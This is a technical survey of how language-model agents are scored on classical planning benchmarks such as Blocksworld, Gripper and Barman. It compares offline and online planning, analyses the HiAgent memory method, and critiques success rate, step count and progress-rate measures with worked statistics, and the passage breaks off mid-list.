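| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 25.0 | 12.5 |
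| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5 | 27.5 | 7.5 |

GPT-4o solved 77.5% of tasks offline (31 tasks) and 40% online (16 tasks). This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the offline figure is the best of six attempts with different prompts and the online figure is the best of three. With the simplest method in each form, the gap is 17.5 points. Across all models and methods, the average was 38% offline and 21% online.

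The drop was largest in Blocksworld, from 30.2% to 7.3%, and smallest in Gripper, from 46.4% to 37.5%. One agent solved all eight solvable Gripper tasks online. The drop may be smaller in Gripper because an agent can repeat a short routine there, while in Blocksworld it has to keep working out which blocks are clear.

The models failed mainly because they lost track of which actions were possible at each point. Online, an action with an unmet precondition ended about two thirds of the runs on solvable tasks, whichever agent design the model used. Offline, between 46% and 64% of the plans contained such an action, depending on the prompting method. Executable plans that missed the goal were much less common.

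The online agents could check the current state before acting, but they did so before only 7.3% of their actions. They averaged 5.8 actions and half a check per run, and in 58% of the runs that included any action, they never checked the state.

Every action has a predictable result, so an agent can safely skip a check if it keeps careful track of the state. The offline planners couldn't check the state at all, yet they did better than the online agents. The lack of checks explains why the agents gained nothing from working online, but not why they did worse.

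Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents were overconfident and committed to actions before they had a complete plan. This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. A direct test would be to make the agents write out a full plan before their first action, as in the proof, and see whether the gap disappears.

More elaborate methods helped little despite the extra computation. Tree of Thoughts used about 22 times as many tokens as direct prompting and lowered the success rate of three of the four models. The critic received the same history as the agent and could not check the state, so it did little to prevent forbidden actions. Its rejections also used up calls, and 15% of its runs on solvable tasks hit the call limit, compared with 0.6% for ReAct.

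Chain-of-thought prompting looked more useful. With it, GPT-4o solved nine tasks it had failed without it, and failed one it had solved. But no difference between methods was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. With only 40 solvable tasks, an offline difference had to be at least 25 points to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a real but moderate benefit.

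The scores are out of date as a guide to what language models can do. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose four models that are not trained to reason at length, because the prompting methods were invented for such models. All four are far behind the best models of late 2026.

The gap between the two forms might also be different for newer models, because a reasoning model that works through the whole task before its first action would be close to the agent in the proof. The study ran each method only once per task, so it does not measure how much results vary between runs.

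### Tasks that cannot be solved

Ten of the 50 tasks have no solution. In a Blocksworld example, the goal is a circular tower, such as A on B and B on A. In a Logistics example, the destination city has no truck. The correct answer is that no plan exists, and the instructions explain how to say so.

The models gave this response in 32 of 360 runs, or 8.9%. The rate was about the same offline and online. More than half of the offline successes came from one Gripper task in which neither gripper can ever pick up a ball. No model recognized an impossible Blocksworld task offline.

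The models made the opposite mistake, claiming that a solvable task had no solution, in only one of the 1,440 runs on solvable tasks. They seem to have had a strong tendency to attempt whatever they were given, which a test made up entirely of solvable tasks would not have revealed. AgentBoard's goals are all attainable, so assuming that a solution exists never lowers an agent's score.

Reasoning models may be better at recognizing unsolvable tasks, but the evidence cited in the study comes from an early one, OpenAI's o1-preview, released in 2024. It recognized 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld tasks.

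### Fatal and recoverable mistakes

Ending a run at the first invalid action lowers scores substantially, and more so on longer tasks. Ma and colleagues report that 93% of GPT-4's actions in the AgentBoard planning tasks were valid. If each action independently has a 7% chance of being invalid, and the first invalid action ends the run, the agent has about a 23% chance (0.93²⁰) of getting through 20 actions. If an invalid action only wastes a turn, the agent needs about 21 or 22 turns on average to complete 20 valid actions.

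In practice, GPT-4 finished about 62% of the AgentBoard tasks. The calculation is rough, because real mistakes tend to cluster and an agent might be more careful if it knew a mistake was fatal. Even so, it shows the same agent could look fairly competent under one rule and hopeless under the other.

Which rule is better depends on the purpose of the test. A fatal rule measures whether an agent is reliable at every step, which matters when it controls something like a busy server. A forgiving rule measures whether the agent eventually reaches the goal, but it also rewards trial and error, so it helps to include a program that picks actions at random, as Stein and colleagues did. All four of their language-model modes clearly beat it, so the models were doing more than guessing.

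Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues acknowledge that a forgiving rule would favour online agents. They also recommend it for real systems, in the form of a validator that blocks forbidden actions. They leave open whether their agents would then recover and reach the goal.

A study with fully recoverable mistakes suggests that the benefit may be small. Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, built a simulator called PyPDDLEngine, which a language model operates through seven tools. The agent can carry out an action, see the resulting state, list the actions that are currently possible, look back at what it has done, and return to the start whenever it likes. The three online environments compare as follows:

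| Environment | After a permitted action | After a forbidden action | List of possible actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBoard (Ma and colleagues) | New state | Error message, state unchanged | On request |
| October 2026 study (Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues) | Confirmation only, state on request | Run ends | No, only the general rules |
| PyPDDLEngine (Göbel and colleagues) | New state, and whether the goal is reached | Report of failure, with the option to start again | On request |

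Göbel and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and relatively cheap model, 102 Blocksworld tasks from the planning competitions, with a limit of 180 seconds per task. In one condition, the model acted step by step in the simulator. In the other, it wrote a complete plan, and if a validator rejected the plan, it started over without being told what was wrong.

The model solved 68 tasks (66.7%) by acting one step at a time and 65 (63.7%) by writing whole plans. Acting one step at a time used 5.7 times as many tokens per solved task. A classical planner solved 87 tasks in the same time.

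A difference of three tasks is too small to show that acting is better, especially since each method had only one run per task. Acting did worse in one group of ten difficult tasks, where the model solved two by acting and five by writing whole plans. But on another difficult task, acting produced a valid plan of 186 actions, while every other method ran out of time.

In the October 2026 study, a model planning offline could submit only one plan. In this comparison it could keep trying until time ran out, and it typically made 15 attempts on the tasks it failed. Both methods therefore let the model recover from mistakes, either after a single action or after a whole plan. The choice between them made little difference to the results.

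Göbel and colleagues think the feedback was the problem. A programmer's tests show that the code is wrong and often where the error is. The simulator reports only that an action was possible and the current state, so the agent has to judge for itself whether it is getting closer to the goal. They propose adding an estimate of the remaining distance to each observation, which would test this explanation directly.

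Time may also have played a part. An agent that acts step by step has to respond after every action, which is slow on tasks that need hundreds of actions. Of the step-by-step agent's 34 failures, 28 were timeouts.

In the other six failures, the agent stopped early because it judged the task unsolvable. The same model found valid plans for four of these tasks when it wrote the whole plan at once, so they were solvable. The other two almost certainly were too, because in Blocksworld any possible arrangement of the blocks can be turned into any other. The models in the October 2026 study hardly ever gave up on a solvable task, but this agent did so in 6% of its runs.

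## Success rate and step count, and how the step limit links them

The *success rate* is the share of tasks in which the agent reaches all the goal conditions within the limits of the test. It does not distinguish between failures from giving up, making a fatal mistake or running out of steps. The *step count* is the number of actions the agent used, usually averaged over tasks. The average usually includes failed runs, which often last until the step limit, so an agent that solves more tasks tends to have a lower step count even if it works no more efficiently.

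### What each measure counts

Suppose a test has N tasks and a step limit of L. Let Tᵢ be the step at which all the goal conditions of task i first hold together, with Tᵢ = ∞ if that never happens. The success rate is then

S(L) = (number of tasks with Tᵢ ≤ L) / N.

If every failed run continues to the limit, the mean step count is

M(L) = (1/N) Σ min(Tᵢ, L).

Tests differ in whether the agent has to report that it has finished. In AgentBoard's planning tasks, a run succeeds once all the goal conditions hold. In the October 2026 study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the agent also has to announce that it has reached the goal. This requirement can affect the success rate a good deal. On AgentBoard's tool tasks, where the agent has to write "finish", Ma and colleagues found that CodeLlama-34b often left the word out. It got further through the database queries than the smaller CodeLlama-13b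 but completed only 13.3% of them, compared with 25.0% for the smaller model.

An agent can also use more steps than its plan has actions. In AgentBoard, a forbidden action uses up a step, and so does a request for the list of possible actions. An agent that asked for the list before each action in the Sussman anomaly would need 12 steps to carry out the optimal six-action plan.

### Failures that score the same

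The twelve-block task from Yu and colleagues needs at least 24 actions. With a limit of 30 steps, an agent that makes four detours of two actions each would be two actions from the goal when the run stops. It would score zero, the same as an agent that tries to pick up a covered block 30 times in a row. A Barman agent that fills its only shaker with the wrong ingredients at step 6 and can never recover would also score zero.

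These agents need different remedies. The first needs a few more steps, the second needs to respond to error messages, and the third needs to check the recipe before it pours. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) similarly criticize pass-or-fail scoring of long office and programming tasks, because an agent that completes eight of ten subtasks gets the same zero as one that completes only one.

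Evaluators can recover some of this information by recording how each run ended. Göbel and colleagues, for example, separate timeouts from runs in which the agent gave up.

### What the step limit does

A step limit can make a task impossible. Yu and colleagues' three-cocktail Barman plan has 36 actions, so an agent following it would fail under a limit of 30. In Tyreworld, replacing two flat tyres takes 30 actions, so an agent with the same limit could not waste a step.

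A step limit can make an inefficient plan fail. In Gripper with eight balls, a robot that uses both grippers needs 23 actions, and a robot that uses only one needs 31. Under a limit of 40, both succeed and differ only in step count. Under a limit of 30, the second robot fails, although its plan is valid.

A fixed step limit is much stricter on long tasks than on short ones. A limit of thirty steps is five times what the Sussman anomaly requires but only 1.25 times what the twelve-block task requires. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues avoid most of this problem by basing the limit on the length of the shortest plan.

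The mean step count depends on the step limit even when the agent's behaviour doesn't. An agent that solves half its tasks in ten steps each, and runs out of steps on the rest, averages 15 steps with a limit of 20 and 25 steps with a limit of 40.

The two measures have an exact relationship if failed runs always last until the limit. After t steps, the share of runs still going is 1 − S(t), and each of these runs adds one more step to the total. So

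M(L) = Σ (1 − S(t)), summed from t = 0 to L − 1.

The mean step count is the area above the curve that shows the share of tasks the agent has solved by each step. It adds information about when the successes came, but the full curve already shows this.

That curve would also show how much a score depends on the chosen step limit. Ma and colleagues plot something close to it, the average share of goal conditions met after each step. On the planning tasks, GPT-4 and Claude 2 kept advancing throughout the 30 steps, while most of the open-weight models stopped advancing after about six. A higher limit would probably have helped GPT-4 and Claude 2 but made little difference to those open-weight models, widening the gap.

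### AgentBoard's scores from 2024

The table gives results for eight of the models that Ma and colleagues tested on AgentBoard's 60 planning tasks. The intervals are calculated from the number of tasks solved.

| Model | Tasks solved | Success rate (%) | 95% interval (%) | Valid actions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 37 | 61.7 | 49–73 | 93.0 |
| Claude 2 | 24 | 40.0 | 29–53 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 12 | 20.0 | 12–32 | 40.1 |
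| Claude 3 Haiku | 8 | 13.3 | 7–24 | 35.4 |
| Text-Davinci-003 | 7 | 11.7 | 6–22 | 72.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3 | 5.0 | 2–14 | 66.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k | 2 | 3.3 | 1–11 | 77.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0 | 0.0 | 0–6 | 56.7 |

All these models are more than two years old, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The scores still show that the share of valid actions is a poor guide to success. More than three quarters of GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k's actions were valid, yet it solved only two tasks. Llama 3 70B solved 12, even though the environment rejected most of its actions. An agent can take valid actions that achieve nothing, such as picking up a block and putting it down again.

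The intervals are wide because 60 tasks is a small sample. For GPT-4, the standard error is √(0.617 × 0.383 / 60), or about 6.3 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends about twice that on each side. The Wilson method, which works better for small samples, gives 49% to 73%. If Ma and colleagues had written another 60 tasks of the same kind, GPT-4 might have solved half of them or nearly three quarters.

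This calculation assumes the tasks are a random sample, but Ma and colleagues chose them by hand, and tasks from the same domain resemble one another. If an agent misunderstands how to clean a shaker, it may fail many Barman tasks for that one reason. The interval therefore probably understates the uncertainty about other planning tasks.

### Retries and repeated runs

Running the same tasks repeatedly shows how much the results vary between runs. Ma and colleagues report an average of 59.5% for GPT-4 over repeated runs, with a margin of 3.9 points, and 6.1% for GPT-3.5, with a margin of 1.9 points. The results varied even though the models were set to choose the most likely continuation every time, which should remove most of the randomness.

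A stable total can hide changes in individual tasks. GPT-4 might solve the same 37 tasks on every run, or it might have a 62% chance on each of the 60. Someone who wants to rely on the agent needs to know which. Khanal and colleagues distinguish *pass@1*, the chance of success on one run, from *pass^k*, the chance that all of k runs succeed. If every task had the same chance p, and the runs were independent, then

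- the chance that all k runs succeed would be pᵏ, and
- the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If GPT-4 had a 0.617 chance of solving each task on each of three independent runs, it would be expected to solve 23% of tasks in all three runs and 94% in at least one. If it instead always solved the same 37 tasks, both figures would be 61.7%. The real values lie between these two cases and can't be determined from a single success rate.

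Khanal and colleagues cite a set of retail customer-service tasks on which GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on one run, but succeeded on all of eight runs only 25% of the time. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, the second figure would have been about 2%, so the model could evidently do some of the tasks reliably and others only occasionally.

Retries, by contrast, raise the success rate. When Göbel and colleagues let Claude Haiku 4.5 keep submitting whole Blocksworld plans, it solved 65 tasks with a median of two attempts, so it solved at most 32 of them on the first attempt. If the model had been allowed only one plan per task, its success rate would have been at most 31.4%, instead of 63.7%.

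Success rates with and without retries are both valid, but they measure different things. A planning program with a built-in validator can easily discard bad plans, so its users may care only whether it finds a valid one in time. A robot that acts on its first plan can't discard a bad one and try again. Reports should therefore not treat a score of 64% with retries as equivalent to a score of 64% without them.

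### HiAgent: a test of better memory

The link between success rate and step count matters most when researchers claim that a method improves both. *HIAGENT* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) claims this for a way of managing an agent's memory, tested on AgentBoard's four planning domains and on Jericho, a collection of text adventure games.

Hu and colleagues suspected that a long history of actions and observations clutters the prompt and makes it harder for an agent to choose well. Their agent, HiAgent, organizes the history around subgoals:

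1. The model writes a subgoal, such as getting the tools out of the boot.
2. It chooses actions one at a time, with the full record of its work on that subgoal in the prompt.
3. When it judges that it has reached the subgoal, it writes a new one.
4. A separate call to the same model condenses the old record into a one-line summary and notes whether the agent reached the subgoal. The summary replaces the record.
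5. If the agent later needs the details, it can ask for the full record of an earlier subgoal.

Both agents used GPT-4-turbo, with one worked example and a limit of 30 steps. In the table, each arrow goes from the plain agent's result to HiAgent's, and the last column shows HiAgent's prompt length relative to the plain agent's.

| Domain | Success rate (%) | Progress rate (%) | Mean steps | Prompt length (%) |
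|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 30 → 60 | 35.0 → 80.0 | 25.0 → 18.6 | 67 |
| Gripper | 50 → 50 | 87.8 → 86.3 | 25.2 → 24.8 | 50 |
| Tyreworld | 10 → 60 | 39.3 → 75.8 | 28.4 → 19.0 | 74 |
| Barman | 10 → 30 | 17.5 → 40.8 | 26.9 → 24.5 | 67 |
| Jericho | 5 → 10 | 13.5 → 29.9 | 26.6 → 26.2 | 67 |

Across the five domains, success doubled on average from 21% to 42%, and runs took 19% less time on average despite the extra calls for summaries. The conference version, *HiAgent* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), reports the same results and adds that memory could still become a problem in extremely long tasks.

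Gripper is an exception, because HiAgent halved the prompt length there without solving any more tasks. The plain agent's failed runs had met about three quarters of their goal conditions on average, so many may only have needed more steps to carry the remaining balls. If so, their main problem was the step limit, and better memory would not have helped much.

The doubling also starts from a surprisingly low baseline. The reported averages are consistent with ten tasks each for Blocksworld and Tyreworld and 20 each for Gripper and Barman. If so, the plain agent solved 16 of the 60 planning tasks and HiAgent solved 28. Ma and colleagues' plain GPT-4 agent had solved 37. The two studies used different versions of GPT-4, and small differences in the prompts or code could also matter. Whatever the cause, it had a larger effect than HiAgent's memory, so only the comparison between Hu and colleagues'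 own two agents can show how much the method helps.

### Which part of HiAgent helped?

Hu and colleagues tested reduced versions of HiAgent on Tyreworld. The versions without summaries used the last observation from each subgoal instead.

| Version | Success rate (%) | Mean steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 10 | 28.4 |
| Subgoals, with the full history kept | 40 | 22.8 |
| HiAgent without summaries or retrieval | 30 | 26.2 |
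| HiAgent without summaries | 30 | 24.2 |
| HiAgent without retrieval | 50 | 21.2 |
| Full HiAgent | 60 | 19.0 |

Writing subgoals accounts for more of the improvement than managing memory does. Having the agent write subgoals while keeping its entire history raised the success rate from 10% to 40%, and replacing the history with summaries added another 20 points. Hu and colleagues reasonably present this as evidence that memory matters beyond subgoals, but 20 points here is probably two tasks. The evidence for retrieval is a difference of 10 points, or one task, and the progress rate was slightly higher without it.

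The summaries may be especially useful in Tyreworld, where an observation can report only the latest change. In the prompt's sample run, the agent opens the boot and reads only "Boot is open." If it kept only that from a subgoal, it would have no record of which tools it was holding. In Blocksworld, where observations describe all the blocks, the last observation might work nearly as well as a summary. Hu and colleagues did not run these reduced versions there.

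The HiAgent paper also measures the share of actions that the environment accepted at each point in a run. In Blocksworld, the plain agent's share fell below 10% after step 20, while HiAgent's stayed above 80% late in its runs. The paper attributes the drop to the growing history. But runs stop when they reach the goal, so the figures for late steps come only from tasks that the agent had not yet solved. Part of the drop could come from runs in which the agent was already stuck and kept repeating the same mistake.

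### Did HiAgent really save steps?

In Blocksworld, HiAgent averaged 6.4 fewer steps than the plain agent. At least part of this difference comes from HiAgent succeeding twice as often, because each additional success replaces a run that would otherwise have continued towards step 30.

To separate the two effects, let s be the success rate, m the mean step count over all runs and L the limit. No failed run can last longer than L, so successful runs must average at least

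(m − (1 − s)L) / s steps.

If every failed run lasted the full 30 steps, successful runs averaged (25.0 − 0.7 × 30) / 0.3, or 13.3 steps, for the plain agent and (18.6 − 0.4 × 30) / 0.6, or 11.0 steps, for HiAgent.

If the plain agent had solved 60% of the tasks without becoming faster on the ones it solved, its mean would have been 0.6 × 13.3 + 0.4 × 30, or 20.0 steps. Higher success alone would therefore account for 5.0 of the 6.4 steps saved. By the same calculation, it would account for 8.0 of the 9.4 steps saved in Tyreworld.

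Even the remaining 1.4-step reduction in Blocksworld may not be a gain in efficiency. HiAgent solved more tasks than the plain agent, so the sets of solved tasks differ. If the additional tasks had short solutions, they would lower HiAgent's average step count even if it worked no more efficiently.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption about failed runs. If those runs averaged 28 steps instead of 30, the plain agent's successful runs would have averaged 18.0 steps, and the higher success rate would explain only 3.0 of the 6.4 steps.

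The assumption that every failed run lasts 30 steps may be wrong. For the plain agent in Barman, the formula gives successful runs an average length of (26.85 − 0.9 × 30) / 0.1, or −1.5 steps, which is impossible. Either some failed runs ended before step 30 or the code counted their steps differently. The formula also gives negative values for Jericho. A run in a text adventure might end early because the character dies, but nothing similar can happen in Barman, where an agent that has ruined its shaker can still pick up glasses. Readers could calculate the saving in steps directly if they had the length of each run.

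### Three successes against six

If Blocksworld has ten tasks, the improvement from 30% to 60% is an increase from three successes to six. The 95% confidence intervals are 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%. If the two agents were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts.

That test treats the two sets of results as unrelated, but both agents attempted the same tasks, so a *paired* comparison is possible. This comparison ignores tasks that both agents solved or both failed, and counts how many of the others each agent solved. The best case for HiAgent is that it solved the plain agent's three tasks and three more. But if the agents were equally good, there would be a 25% chance that three disagreements all favoured the same agent (2 × 0.5³). Pairing makes the evidence somewhat stronger, but ten tasks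 are still too few. With 20 tasks and the same success rates, that chance would be 3%.

The result for all four planning domains together is more convincing. Fisher's test on the 28 successes against 16 gives a p-value of about 0.04. HiAgent therefore probably helped GPT-4-turbo on these tasks, though the data cannot reliably show which domains benefited.

Hu and colleagues ran paired Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which use the direction and relative size of each difference. They found significant improvements in progress rate (p = 0.00002) and step count (p = 0.0016), but they did not test success rate. The step-count test also has the problem described above. When HiAgent solves a task in 12 steps and the plain agent fails at step 30, the test counts a saving of 18 steps, even though the plain agent found no solution to compare.

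It is also unclear how far the benefit extends to other models and tasks. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open-source models with a different kind of memory on programming, web research and document processing tasks. On the long tasks, none of the models did better with it, and some did worse.

Later researchers can avoid some of these problems because Ma and colleagues released their baseline runs, and their software saves a log for each task. Outcomes for 13 models on individual tasks from their suite are also available online. Anyone testing a new agent on the same tasks can use these records to make a paired comparison instead of just comparing two percentages.

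### Fairer measures of efficiency

Comparing step counts only on tasks that every method solved removes the effect of differing success rates. Göbel and colleagues did this for the 49 Blocksworld tasks that all four of their methods solved. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged about 51 actions when it wrote the whole plan at once and 55 when it acted step by step. A classical planner that stopped at its first solution averaged 97, and a version that kept looking for shorter plans averaged 58.

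This comparison is fair to each method on those 49 tasks, but it leaves out the other 53, including most of the hardest. The selection also depends on the weakest method, so adding a poor agent would shrink the set of shared tasks and change the other agents' averages, even if their plans stayed the same.

Plan length can also miss much of the work. For their step-by-step agent, Göbel and colleagues measured only the final plan it submitted. An agent that abandoned five long attempts before finding a short plan would look very efficient. Counting all its actions, including those in abandoned attempts, would measure effort better.

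Another measure is the optimal plan length divided by the length of the agent's plan. An optimal plan scores 1. In the Sussman anomaly, taking ten actions instead of six gives a score of 0.6. A robot that moves eight balls using only one gripper scores 23/31, or 0.74. Unlike a raw step count, this ratio accounts for the fact that some tasks need more actions than others.

A score that divides the length of the shortest plan by the number of actions taken penalizes the same mistake more on a short task. A two-action detour lowers the score to 0.75 if the shortest plan has six actions, but only to 0.92 if it has 24. Subtracting the shortest plan's length from the number of actions taken is a better way to measure how many moves an agent wastes.

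Both calculations need the length of the shortest possible plan, which may be too hard to find for large tasks. Göbel and colleagues used the planner that kept improving its plans as a "near-optimised" reference. In one group of ten tasks, its plans averaged 37.6 actions, while the plans Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all at once averaged 27.4. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an efficiency of 1.37, but efficiency can't exceed 1 when the reference plans are optimal. For large tasks, evaluators can report the ratio to the best known plan, but the score will change whenever someone finds a shorter one.

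Some evaluators may prefer a single number that gives failed tasks a score of zero and successful ones their efficiency ratio, but this brings back the original ambiguity. An agent that solves every task with plans twice as long as necessary scores 0.5, and so does one that solves half the tasks with the shortest possible plans and fails the rest. Only the first agent could raise its score by shortening its successful plans.

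## Progress rate: partial credit for goals reached

A Gripper agent that delivers 19 of 20 balls before its steps run out fails the task, just like an agent that never moves. To distinguish such runs, AgentBoard also reports a *progress rate*, the largest share of goal conditions that held at once at any point in a run. This rate doesn't measure how many actions the agent still needed, so in Blocksworld an agent can raise it while moving further from the goal.

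### How AgentBoard calculates it

In the planning tasks, Ma and colleagues compare each state with the goal. If G is the set of goal conditions and P is the set of facts that hold in the state, the state's score is

f = |G ∩ P| / |G|.

Suppose the goal is to have A on B and B on the table. If both blocks are on the table, one of the two conditions holds and the score is 0.5. The progress rate after t steps is the highest score so far:

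r_t = max f(sᵢ), over i = 0, 1, …, t.

It never falls, and it reaches 1 only when all the goal conditions hold together.

For household chores and several other kinds of task, Ma and colleagues use hand-labelled subgoals instead. The task of putting a clean egg in the microwave has four: open the fridge, take the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave. An agent earns 25% for opening the fridge, even though that isn't part of the goal. In the planning tasks, useful preparation earns credit only if it also makes a goal condition true.

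Labelling subgoals by hand takes a lot of work. Each task needs a single set of subgoals, so Ma and colleagues had to reword 36 of their 90 science tasks. In one, they specified that the agent should vaporize a liquid with a stove, because a blast furnace would also have worked. When they checked a sample of their labels, they found errors in a quarter of the text adventures.

A language model can reduce the work of writing subgoals. In *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, Qin, Yin and Wang (2026) wrote general rules once and had a model apply them to 87 tasks, which produced 713 checklist items. A second model then marked each item from the run's log. The chance that a successful run outscored a failed one was about 69%, compared with 62% when a model gave each run a single overall mark. The improvement was modest, and planning tasks don't need such a checklist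 because a program can check their goal conditions directly.

### Telling weak models apart

The main argument for progress rate is that success rate gives little information about models that almost never succeed. Ma and colleagues give the example of Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, which succeeded on 2.1% and 3.9% of tasks, averaged over AgentBoard's nine kinds of task. Their progress rates were further apart, at 18.9% and 24.6%.

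This example doesn't apply to the planning tasks. Neither model solved any of them, and their progress rates were 4.1% for Llama and 4.7% for Mistral. In repeated runs Llama was ahead, with 4.8% to Mistral's 4.5%. About three fifths of the overall gap in progress rate came from science experiments and database queries.

Other models support the argument better. Five models each solved two of the 60 planning tasks, but their progress rates ranged from 9.7% to 22.6%. Progress rate also includes the successes, each of which counts as 100%. If S is the success rate and Q is the average progress on failed tasks, the overall progress rate is

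S + (1 − S)Q.

The last column of the table uses this formula to work out Q.

| Model | Planning tasks solved (of 60) | Progress rate (%) | Average progress on failed tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 37 | 81.2 | 51 |
| Claude 2 | 24 | 61.4 | 36 |
| Llama 3 70B | 12 | 32.2 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3 | 25.0 | 21 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k | 2 | 22.6 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 20.1 | 17 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 2 | 18.5 | 16 |
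| AgentLM-70b | 2 | 13.0 | 10 |
| Lemur-70b | 2 | 9.7 | 7 |

Llama 3 70B has a higher progress rate than GPT-3.5-Turbo only because it solved more tasks. On the tasks it failed, it met a smaller share of the goal conditions. Reporting only the two headline percentages hides this difference. The difference doesn't mean Llama is the weaker model, since the two models failed different tasks and the ones Llama failed may have been harder.

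### The comparison with human ratings

Ma and colleagues also checked whether the progress rate agrees with human judgment. They collected 60 runs by GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-67b for each of eight kinds of task. Four raters read each run and scored it 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, without seeing the automatic score. The average rating had a correlation above 0.95 with the progress rate on every kind of task.

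The raters were four of the paper's authors. They knew how the measure worked and had a stake in it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than outsiders' agreement would be.

A high correlation is also easy to get when many runs succeed completely or achieve nothing. Suppose a third of the runs score 100% from both the raters and the formula, and another third score 0% from both. The remaining runs get either 25% or 75% from each, with no relation between the two scores. The overall correlation would still be 0.89. Correlations for the partly successful runs alone would be more informative.

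Human raters can make the same mistake as the formula. Someone who sees that an agent has met one of two goal conditions may well give it 50% without working out whether the agent will have to undo that condition.

### A wrong start that earns half marks

The Sussman anomaly illustrates this mistake. C starts on A, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. An agent that immediately stacks B on C meets half the goal conditions in two actions but buries A under two blocks. The table compares these two actions with the correct plan. The *distance to the goal* is the number of actions in the shortest plan from the current state.

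| Actions taken | Correct plan: progress rate | Correct plan: distance | B on C first: progress rate | B on C first: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6 | 0% | 6 |
| 2 | 0% | 4 | 50% | 8 |
| 4 | 50% | 2 | 50% | 6 |
| 6 | 100% | 0 | 50% | 4 |
| 8 | – | – | 50% | 2 |
| 10 | – | – | 100% | 0 |

After two actions, the agent with the higher progress rate is twice as far from the goal as the agent following the correct plan, which gets no credit until its fourth action. While the other agent repairs its mistake, its distance from the goal falls from eight to two, but its progress rate doesn't change.

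If both agents finish, both score 100%. The distortion affects failed runs, which are the ones partial credit is supposed to distinguish.

Progress rate can be more misleading in larger tasks. Suppose five blocks are on the table and the goal is a tower with A on B, B on C, C on D and D on E. The shortest plan has eight actions. An agent that stacks C, B and A on D without first putting D on E has met three of the four goal conditions, so its progress rate is 75%. But it now has to take the three blocks off D, move D onto E and put the three blocks back. That takes 14 actions, nearly twice as many as it needed at the start.

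The score also depends on how the test's designers write the goal. In the anomaly, C has to end up on the table because it can't go anywhere else, so adding "C is on the table" to the goal wouldn't change which plans are valid. But after two actions, the correct plan and the wrong start would then both score one third, whereas under the original goal the wrong start scores higher.

### Goals that hold at the start

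In some tasks, part of the goal is true before the agent does anything. Ma and colleagues write that the progress rate starts at 0, but their formula includes the starting state s₀, so it gives these tasks a starting rate above 0.

The difference would be large in the one-tyre Tyreworld task, where five of the eight goal conditions hold at the start. By the formula, an agent that did nothing would score 62.5%. Leaving out only the starting state wouldn't solve the problem, because opening the boot breaks just one of the five conditions, so the progress rate would jump from 0 to 50%.

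AgentBoard's Tyreworld scores don't fit this pattern. The plain agent that Hu and colleagues compared with HiAgent averaged only 39.3% there, less than the formula would give an agent that did nothing in the one-tyre task. This may be because AgentBoard's goals list fewer conditions or because its software handles conditions that hold at the start differently, but the paper doesn't say which.

Under the formula, an agent that followed the 19-action Tyreworld plan perfectly would start at 62.5% and stay there until its fifteenth action, so an agent halfway through the job would get the same score as one that had not started.

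*ProCredit* (2026), which uses progress to train agents, avoids the problem by counting only conditions that are false at the start, so progress begins at 0. Tyreworld would have three such conditions: the spare wheel is on the hub, the spare is inflated and the flat wheel is in the boot. But an agent could reach 100% with the nuts undone, the tools on the ground and the boot open, so evaluators would still need to check the complete goal separately.

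### Preparation that earns nothing

In Barman, the progress rate can be too coarse to show partial progress. When the goal is a single cocktail, only the last action meets it, so the progress rate is the same as the success rate. An agent that only has to pour the finished drink scores zero, the same as an agent that has ruined its only shaker.

With three cocktails, the score rises in steps of one third. An agent that serves two cocktails and then ruins the shaker gets 67%. This is a fair measure of the result, since two of the three drinks were served, but it doesn't mean the agent is two thirds of the way to finishing.

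The measure works best in Gripper, where the robot never has to undo one delivery to make another. With four balls, it has delivered half of them after five of the eleven actions in the shortest plan. The score still rises only when the robot drops a ball in the right room, so carrying two balls to the door doesn't raise it.

### Credit for progress that the agent undoes

The progress rate is the highest score an agent reaches, even if the agent later undoes its work. An agent that puts B on C and then takes it off again keeps its 50%. *PartHackBench* (Yang, Xie and Xiong, 2026) found that when two runs ended with the same goals met, best-so-far scoring could give more credit to the one that had reached other goals and reversed them. Best-so-far scoring also missed all 14 cases in which a run undid earlier progress, while scoring the final state caught all 14, as it must by definition.

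*SkillGen* (2025) defines progress rate more loosely, giving credit for every subgoal the agent achieved at any step, even if the subgoals never held at the same time. In the anomaly, an agent could put B on C, move B and then C to the table, and put A on B. Each condition held at some point, so the agent would score 100% under this definition. AgentBoard's formula gives the same run 50%, so progress rates from different papers may not be comparable.

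Some measures also reward early progress. Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, use the area under a curve of progress over time, and they state that this assumes an agent can't undo a completed milestone. The assumption suits a task such as sending a message, but not Blocksworld. If the curve for the anomaly plots best-so-far progress, the area over the first five actions is 1.75 for the wrong start and 0.75 for the correct plan. Over ten actions, it is 4.5 for the wrong start and 5.5 for the correct plan, so which start looks better depends on when measurement stops.

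### Other ways to measure partial progress

Three unfinished runs of the Sussman anomaly show how the alternatives differ. Each run uses six steps.

- **Stuck after a wrong start:** the agent stacks B on C and then tries four forbidden actions.
- **Repairing a wrong start:** the agent stacks B on C, then puts B and C on the table.
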